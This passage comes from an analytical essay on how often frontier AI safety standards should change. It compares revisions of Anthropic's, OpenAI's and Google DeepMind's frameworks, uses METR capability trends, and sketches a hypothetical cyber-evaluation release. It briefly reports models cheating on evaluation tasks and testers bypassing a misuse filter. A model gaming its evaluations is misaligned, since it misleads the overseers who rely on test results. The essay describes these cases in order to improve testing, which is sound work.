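| 2.0 | October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three, and no fixed list of tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
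| 3.0 | February 2026 | Regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals, and outside review in some cases | Pledge to pause whatever competitors do |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's trust may demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons | Revised rules for updates between reports |
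| 3.4 | July 2026 | Duty to disclose that a report has redactions | Fewer employees see unredacted reports |

A few entries in the table could go in either column. For example, version 3.3 revised its weapons threshold to "better track the threat model of concern", but it is unclear from the changelog whether more or fewer models would now meet it.

Anthropic's policy at first named particular tests in advance. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced them with a general duty to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its most accurate tests changed so often that getting the board to approve them beforehand was impractical. It also dropped some specific rules of method, such as spending 1% of computing power on elicitation, because new research could make them obsolete. The policy now stays current for longer, but readers can no longer tell from it how a model will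 be tested.

Along with version 2.0, Anthropic admitted several lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month limit, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and it had replaced its autonomy tests although the old policy arguably had to be amended first. Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the limit to six months. Its reason, that rushing makes testing worse, is believable, and a three-day delay hardly matters, but the company was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed.

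The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. In the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence, to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's filters, and that the few employees who might be able to steal weights added little risk. That may well be right, but in 3GPP's terms the revision was a functional change to a specification just before its first use, which a freeze is meant to prevent.

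### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026.

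Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for revising its safety standard. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so the company no longer expected governments to step in at the higher thresholds. Third, some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND considers its top level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

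All three rest on the argument that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The current policy makes a promise to delay depend on what the competitors are doing. It distinguishes three situations:

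- If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their protections for its own models at that level, and delay until it does.
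- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay. This applies whether or not any model has reached the threshold.

The list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together, some careful and some not, with poor information about one another. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without a policy.

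Critics say Anthropic dropped a promise just as keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. The dates partly support them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and version 3.0 of its policy followed two weeks later. Anthropic openly said that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels, and that the alternative was to define those levels so leniently that compliance would be easy. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than a thousand people signed a statement criticising the company's risk-taking in November, just before its stock market listing. The statement's organisers, who also publish the newsletter, cited the February decision among their reasons.

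People have also disputed how firm the old promise was. In a discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one side pointed to the "escape clauses" in an earlier account of such commitments. The other replied that "we will delay" could hardly have meant "unless the others don't". Version 2 of the policy did have such an exception, which let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 turned that exception into the rule, which is a smaller step than some critics suggest but still the largest loosening in the policy's history.

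The changelog also documents version 3.0 less well than any other change. Most of the smaller updates come with a marked-up copy showing every altered word, but the company's list of versions includes none for version 3.0. The changelog describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a blog post. A marked-up copy might not have been very readable, but a table showing what became of each old commitment would have been.

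### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The new version reduced four risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical", and stopped setting a separate threshold for persuasion. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly disclosed the change.

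OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California's law and the EU Code. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories because the Code includes it. The section on manipulation has little detail. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test for it before. Even so, the Code led OpenAI to restore a subject it had removed, which a changelog could not have done.

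OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has the most explicit change procedure of the three companies' policies. It names who may propose an update, puts the legal department in charge of the process, and requires an assessment at least once a year. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", not explicitly for approval. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public may learn of a new rule a month after it took effect. Anthropic promises to publish changes on or before the date they take effect, so the public may still get no advance notice.

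Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Version 2, in February 2025, added recommended security levels for each threshold and a section on models that might deceive their developers. It also warned that the company's adoption of these measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models. As written, these additions mostly tightened the framework.

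All three companies have tied at least part of their commitments to their competitors' behaviour. Anthropic had made the firmest promise but went furthest in tying its commitments to competitors, a year after Google DeepMind did so. If each company's safeguards depend on the others', a change to one framework can weaken all three. Telephone companies avoid this problem because they all build to the same standards release.

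### What the frameworks and the standards lack

In October 2025, researchers led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards on risk management. Ziosi and colleagues mainly used ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related safety standards.

They found the frameworks quicker to change and more concrete about frontier AI than the general standards. Some frameworks describe early warning signs that trigger deeper testing, which the general standards do not cover, and some have channels for reporting incidents. But the frameworks often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result translates into a probability of harm. Aviation engineers, by contrast, must keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.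 A capability threshold usually describes a frightening scenario without giving a number, so two companies can both say they meet it and mean different things.

The standards use tested vocabulary and generally address whether the whole system works, but they are abstract and were written with other kinds of AI in mind. The paper distinguishes updating a document, which is easy, from continually improving the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of risk management, which the standards require. Developers' changelogs tend to obscure this difference, and the number of versions of a policy is little evidence that the latest controls risk better than earlier ones. The paper recommends that future standards set clear criteria for when a company must update its system.

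The researchers compared published texts, so a company with good private practice and a vague policy would do badly. Several of them also work for standards organisations, which may make them more hopeful about standards than a developer would be. Part of the comparison also dated quickly. The researchers credited Anthropic with matching each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards, but less than five months later Anthropic dropped such lists for future models in version 3.0 of its policy, calling them "overly rigid".

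### Version numbers without a freeze

None of the three developers freezes its safety standard. A 3GPP delegate who wants to change a frozen specification must show that it contains an error, and competitors at the meeting can reject the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the designated officer can propose any change at any time, and the board can approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Outside reviewers may comment on the company's risk reports, and a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but neither has a say in the standard's wording.

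The threshold for automated AI research shows why this matters. The company considers it met if, among other conditions, AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible cause. Twice as fast means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If hardware and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing power grows by a factor of 9. In a year of doubled progress, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

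Version 3.0 left it unclear whether the threshold meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 settled on progress. 3GPP would call that a category F correction. Version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors keep the overall pace level. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress. One could call the decision a correction, since it resolves an ambiguity, or a functional change, since it rules out a situation that some readers would have included. Anthropic, which is bound by the threshold, chose the label itself, whereas in 3GPP competing companies would have argued about it.

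Four months later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, since one is about the company's rate of progress and the other is about a single model. The announcement counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had reworded the threshold to avoid reaching it, but it also exposed another gap in the policy. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold, and it is not obvious what happens when the company has crossed it but no particular model has.

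Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This was probably the company's most important safety decision that year, and it did not require a change to the policy. When Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, the current version was still 3.4, from July.

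## How often would a frontier AI safety standard have to change?

Anthropic has revised its framework eight times in 34 months, about once every four months. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can finish happens to double in about the same time. A standard for the whole industry could hardly change that often, because many more people would have to agree on each version. How much less often it could change and still stay current depends on how fast capabilities grow and how old its evidence already is when it takes effect.

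### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the expert. METR estimates time horizons from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of these tasks and records how long they take.

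According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 shows that the length of task AI models can do has doubled about every 129 days (4.2 months) since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was seven months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the length of task that any particular model can do.

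Other measures also show fast growth. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The metrics aren't fully independent, since researchers tend to choose benchmarks that suit current models.

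The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but it cannot keep doubling because the maximum is 100%.

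New models arrive every two or three months. METR added GPT-5 to its log in August 2025 and four OpenAI successors by April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In mid-September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were at the top of the index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. By mid-November their successors were out, and Hong (2026) had tested them in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

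### How stale a release becomes

Suppose that a release rests on evidence that is L months old when it takes effect, and that it then stays in force for C months. Just before its replacement arrives, its evidence is L + C months old. If a capability doubles every d months, it has by then grown by a factor of

2^((L + C)/d).

3GPP's Release 18 took 27 months from the start of full work to the code freeze, and the gap between 3GPP releases has been around 18 months. If an AI committee worked at that speed, a standard based on the models of January 2024 would take effect in April 2026 and stay in force until October 2027. With a doubling time of four months, growth over those 45 months would be a factor of 2^(45/4), or about 2,400. A much faster committee might finish a release in three months and replace it six months later, which would reduce the factor to 2^(9/4), or about 5.

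| Doubling time | L = 27, C = 18 | L = 3, C = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (round figure) | 2,400 | 4.8 |
| 129 days (METR's fit) | 1,600 | 4.4 |
| 104 days (fast end of the interval) | 9,200 | 6.2 |
| 158 days (slow end) | 410 | 3.3 |
| 7 months (METR's 2025 estimate) | 86 | 2.4 |

The slow committee would also be much less certain how far behind it was. Within METR's confidence interval, its factor could be anywhere from 410 to 9,200, compared with 3 to 6 for the fast committee. Insurers have a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes from the four-month doubling that models built on past losses will always lag behind the risks they are meant to price.

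Cutting a month from L, the age of the evidence when a release takes effect, helps exactly as much as cutting a month from C, the time between releases. A committee under pressure will probably promise more frequent releases, because that is easier than promising fresher evidence. But with L = 27 and METR's current doubling time, task length has grown about 83-fold by the day the release takes effect. Monthly releases would not fix that if each one still relied on evidence 27 months old.

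The formula can also be used to find how long a release should last. If the hardest tasks in a test are ten times as long as the best model can manage, models will take about 14 months to reach that length at the current rate, so L and C together can't exceed 14 months. A committee that needs eight months to get from evidence to a release could keep that release in force for six months, during which each leading developer would bring out two or three new models.

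### Longer tasks and greater danger

A 1,600-fold increase in task length would not make a model 1,600 times as dangerous. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

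METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results a computer can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about real work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If real work is the better guide, d is longer than 129 days and the factors in the table are too high. Hong's results also give some reason for caution, since none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

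Danger can also rise faster than a general measure of capability. GPT-6 Astra scored only modestly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index, 166 to 162, but of the two, only GPT-6 Astra could solve AISI's Zero Energy range. An attack with many steps fails if the model gets stuck on any one of them, so small improvements can have no effect for months until one lets the model complete the attack. Some harms hardly depend on long tasks, since a novice trying to make a pathogen may need correct answers to only a few short questions.

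The staleness factor is therefore more useful for estimating when a test will run out of hard tasks than for estimating harm. A committee still has to ask experts in each field what a model could now help somebody do.

### Fixed dates or triggers?

With calendar releases, everyone knows when the next version is due, so laboratories can book staff and developers can plan their own testing. But AI capabilities don't advance on a fixed schedule. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The best model was then at about five hours. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain (between 5.3 and 66 hours), partly because the test was running out of hard tasks.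 A committee that had chosen a year's tests in January would have faced the same shortage of hard tasks within two months.

The alternative is to start a new release when something happens, such as a model saturating a test. Saturation is fairly easy to observe, but it gives little warning. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had already said in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that it needed longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update with much longer tasks on 20 November, 196 days after the warning. On METR's own trend, the length of tasks that models can complete would have nearly tripled in that time. A saturation trigger should therefore go off well before the test becomes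 useless, perhaps when the best model solves half of it, or the committee should keep harder tests in reserve.

A crossed threshold is harder to observe from outside. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research nine months after it first expressed public doubts about that threshold. Outsiders could not have settled the matter because the evidence was inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly addresses this problem. The company now publishes figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. A standards body could use such figures as triggers if other developers published them too.

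Incidents are usually the clearest triggers for revising a standard, if someone reports them. They also come later than other triggers, after the standard has failed to prevent something, so they are best reserved for urgent corrections.

Public release would be a poor trigger for updating the standard because the most capable models may exist for months before they are released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's data, the company had unreleased internal models in August, September and November 2026, and the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2. While Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts, a standard tied to releases might not change at all, however capable the internal models became.

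Revising the standard on fixed dates, with a limited right to act earlier, looks better than relying on dates or triggers alone. A company whose model might trigger stricter tests has a reason to argue that nothing has happened yet, and it often has the best data. Scheduled revisions avoid that argument because they happen regardless. Triggers would deal with surprises between dates, but they would have to be few and exact, or a new model every two months would bring a new dispute each time.

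### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Lawmakers like thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because developers know the figure roughly before training starts and nobody has to design a test. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Epoch AI estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about one-sixth as much compute each year as it did the year before. A model that needed 10^26 operations one year would need about 1.7 × 10^25 the next and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

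IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and concludes that a rule starting at 10^26 can miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible. But at Epoch AI's rate, better algorithms would cancel out the tenfold reduction in about 15 months.

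Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

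The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, show how much this can matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Developers can also change the loss by changing the training mix or the evaluation format. A limit on loss could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Compute and loss could still help a committee decide which models to test first.

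### Could AI shorten the wait?

AI can already speed up some of the work that goes into L. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If newer models sped up building tests as much, AISI's five months of work on Zero Energy would shrink to under three. That assumption is generous, because the pilot's task was well defined and its result was easy to measure.

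Deciding what to test is harder to hand over to AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. For now, AI can probably write much of the code for a test that people have designed, draft the standard's text and sort public comments. Letting a model help build the test that its successor must pass also creates a conflict of interest, so the committee would need people to check the result.

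Checking the results takes longer than running the tests. METR's roughly 1,000 runs for a new model should finish in about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to restart broken runs, and several people review runs where the model may have cheated. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

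Longer tasks also take longer to calibrate. To find out that a task takes an expert 200 hours, METR needs an expert to spend 200 hours on it, which is five working weeks. Several experts can work at once, but they can't use AI to finish sooner, because the purpose is to measure how long a person takes. Calibration will therefore tend to get slower as models improve, although METR can use estimates instead if it accepts less certain results.

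Consultation has a minimum length too. The ITU's fast procedure allows four weeks for comments, and ISO gives national bodies twelve weeks to vote. Members need time to read the draft, work out what it would cost them and agree on a position, often while doing other work. An AI-written summary might help them start sooner, but a committee that gave them only three days would mostly hear from the companies with the largest policy teams. If consultation and voting take four months, L cannot fall below four months, even if every other step is immediate.

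Faster drafting may not keep a standard current if AI research also speeds up. Newsroom America mentions a November METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Suppose AI helps a committee cut L from nine months to six, with C still at six. At the current doubling time, the growth factor would fall from about 12 to 7. If the doubling time also halved, the factor would be about 51.

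## What would one release of an AI evaluation standard contain?

Suppose a hypothetical committee of developers, independent evaluators and government institutes writes a standard for testing whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Release 1 is already in force, and the committee starts work on Release 2 in January. The dates and scores in this example are also invented, but real evaluators have already met most of the problems the committee runs into.

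### Three stages for a cyber test

| Stage | In a telephone standard | In the invented release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the service does for its user | The harms covered, and the claims a developer must support |
| 2 | Which part of the network does what | The kinds of evidence each claim needs |
| 3 | The exact messages | Test procedures, minimum elicitation, thresholds and report format |

Stage 1 of Release 2 covers one harm: a person with modest skills uses the model to take over a company's network. Before giving outsiders access, the developer must support the claim that the model cannot do this, even with good tools and plenty of computing time. If the model can, the developer must instead show that its safeguards would hold against a skilled attacker who spends two weeks trying to get past them. Developers' existing frameworks typically follow a similar order, assessing capabilities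 first and mitigations second (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

For stage 2, the committee could borrow most of OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which matches each kind of claim to a kind of harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. For a claim about what a model can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness and a budget a capable user might spend. For a claim about safeguards, testers should use the strongest attack the expected adversary could mount. To compare models, testers need to use the same tasks, scoring and budget for all of them.

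These set-ups can give different results for the same model. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when its harness condensed the earlier steps and kept the important information. A shared harness without that feature would have understated its ability. Someone who only wants to rank models might accept that error, but a developer can't accept it when claiming that a model is harmless.

Stage 3 turns this into instructions. Minimum elicitation is hard to specify because results depend on how much testers spend. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Release 2 therefore requires evaluators to raise the budget until results level off. If they run out of money first, they must report the result as a lower bound.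 A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, so the developer would then have to rely on its safeguards.

Evaluators must also read through the runs that appear successful to check for cheating. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 after reviewers threw out the runs in which the model had cheated. A model reaches the threshold in Release 2 if it completely takes over the test network in even one run that passes this kind of review.

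The report format can largely follow *STREAM (ChemBio)*, version 1 of a checklist that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They expect that extending it to cyber would be relatively straightforward. Among other things, a report should give the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, the number of runs, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. STREAM covers only how well developers report their tests, so a bad test with a good report can still score well.

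### Twelve months of Release 2

**January and February: scoping.** Delegates agree on the network takeover but not on how to test for agents that attack someone unprompted, so they leave that test to Release 3. The delay is uncomfortable because AISI's own agents did something similar in 2026, but waiting for agreement would hold up the part that is ready. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how engineers writing a standard for listing the components of AI systems also put off some fields until later releases.

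In March, the committee drafts Task Set A. It contains one large simulated network, used to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and 60 shorter tasks for comparing models. The committee also builds a reserve, Task Set B, and keeps it secret.

In the **April and May trial**, two independent evaluators test the same older model, working only from the draft text. One sees no takeovers in ten attempts and the other sees two. Some of this difference could be luck. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or 35%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 attempts, so the committee raises the minimum from 10 to 30. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy cost $168 in model usage. At that rate, 30 attempts would cost about $5,000, which is little compared with the cost of building the network.

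The evaluators then compare their set-ups and find a second cause. The draft asked for "suitable memory tools", and one harness kept summaries of earlier steps while the other discarded them. The committee rewrites the sentence. STREAM has had a similar but milder trial. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared it with reports from three developers, partly to learn which recommendations were hard to follow.

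Release 2.0 is frozen on 30 June and takes effect the next day. Release 1 stays valid until the end of the year so that developers in the middle of testing can finish.

In August, an evaluator notices that the scoring program counts a takeover when the model has only found a password file that a technician left behind. The change request describes the error and what will happen if nobody fixes it. Release 1 uses the same program, so the committee corrects both releases, and Release 2.0 becomes 2.1.

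Old scores now need correcting too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a real case in which fixing a statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. Taking the same percentage off every old figure would not have corrected them. Release 2 therefore requires evaluators to keep the records of every run, and gives developers 30 days to reissue their reports. The deadline matters because corrections to a text can take a long time to reach products. *The Revision Is the Evidence* (2026) cites research on 14 security weaknesses that stayed in commercial mobile systems after 3GPP had fixed its specifications. The estimated median delay was at least 5.6 years.

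In October, a new model takes over the test network in all 30 attempts and solves 58 of the 60 shorter tasks. It has clearly crossed the threshold, so its developer relies on the second claim instead, but testers get past the model's misuse filter in two days with a previously unknown technique. The committee keeps the text of Release 2.1 but replaces Task Set A with Task Set B, adds the new technique to the attacks that evaluators must try, and proposes that developers also monitor accounts for suspicious activity. Members get 14 days to comment on the proposed safeguard. Reports from then on carry the label "Release 2.1, Task Set B".

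**Release 1 sunsets on 31 December.** From then on, no new report may use it. Old reports remain available under their old label. METR does the same with its original time horizons, which it stopped calculating for models released after November 2025.

### What to freeze and what to leave open

In October the committee could act within weeks because it had decided in advance which parts of the release it could replace.

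| Part | Between releases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, such as what counts as a takeover | Frozen | Everything else depends on them |
| Report format | Frozen | Readers need to compare reports |
| Rules for comparing results across versions | Frozen | Nobody should choose them after seeing the scores |
| Task sets | Replaceable | Models outgrow them, and questions leak |
| Attack methods | Replaceable | Attackers keep finding new ones |
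| Required safeguards | Replaceable | They stop working when attacks improve |

The frozen parts are mostly conventions, which work as long as everyone uses the same ones. Changing the definition of a takeover in October would make the spring results useless for comparison, even if the new definition were slightly better. The replaceable parts become outdated however carefully the committee wrote them, because models and attackers adapt to them. The threshold belongs with the frozen definitions if the committee states it as an event in the world, since a score, such as 40 tasks out of 60, would have to change with the task set.

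Allowing parts of the standard to be replaced between releases also creates a loophole, because a developer whose model is about to fail has every reason to suggest an easier task set or a cheaper safeguard. Anthropic narrowed its security requirements in the same month that it first put them into effect. So the committee needs a rule that allows changes between releases only if they make the tests harder or the safeguards stronger, or if someone shows that the existing ones are faulty. Developers would object, with some justification, that this lets costs rise without a vote. Allowing the committee to reverse any emergency change in the next release, by the normal procedure, would partly address that objection.

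The task sets should stay private. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) warns that a model can benefit even from training on questions that resemble those in a public test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that outside organisations run private tests on many companies' models and publish only the results and measurements.

### Comparing scores from different task sets

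Scores can't be compared directly after the tasks change in October, because 70% on Task Set B does not mean the same as 70% on Task Set A. Examination boards deal with this by having some people sit both exams. AI evaluators can do this more easily, since a model can take every test without tiring. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links different sets of questions this way, using models as the "common persons".

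Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a simple formula for the link. A model with capability C, taking a test of difficulty D, should score

σ(α(C − D)),

where α describes how sharply scores rise with capability and σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

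Suppose the committee ran three older models on both task sets in the spring, and that α is 1 for both.

| Model | Task Set A | Task Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 50% | 27% |
| Older model 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Older model 3 | 88% | 73% |
| New model | 97% (58 of 60) | 88% |

On the formula's scale, the older models are 0, 1 and 2 units above Task Set A's difficulty and −1, 0 and 1 units above Task Set B's, so Task Set B is one unit harder. The new model's 88% on Task Set B puts it 2 units above that set and therefore 3 above Task Set A. The formula predicts that a model at that level will score 95% on Task Set A, which is close to the new model's actual score. The committee can place the next model on the same scale without running Task Set A.

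Real versions are harder to link than those in the invented example. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a set of 170 tasks with one of 228. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) analysed the seven models scored on both versions and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Adding a constant to the old scores on a logarithmic scale, as in the invented example, would therefore have been wrong.

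Seven models were also too few to measure the relationship well. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 23 to 31 models, and recommends choosing them from different families and across the whole range of scores. Assembling such a set afterwards is hard. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. A standard could require developers to keep a few retired models available to evaluators, which would cost far less than building a new test.

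Three smaller precautions follow from the same work. The committee should run both task sets before the old one saturates, because a model that solves every old task provides little information about how the two sets compare. It should also avoid changing the tasks and the software together. METR changed both, but it ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and new software, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software. Finally, the committee should link cyber tasks only to other cyber tasks. Ho and colleagues' single scale predicted scores fairly well overall but underestimated some Claude models at coding, so a general scale could be misleading for a model specialised in cyberattacks. Even a perfect link between two tests would not show that either one measures danger.

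### How the design compares with published proposals

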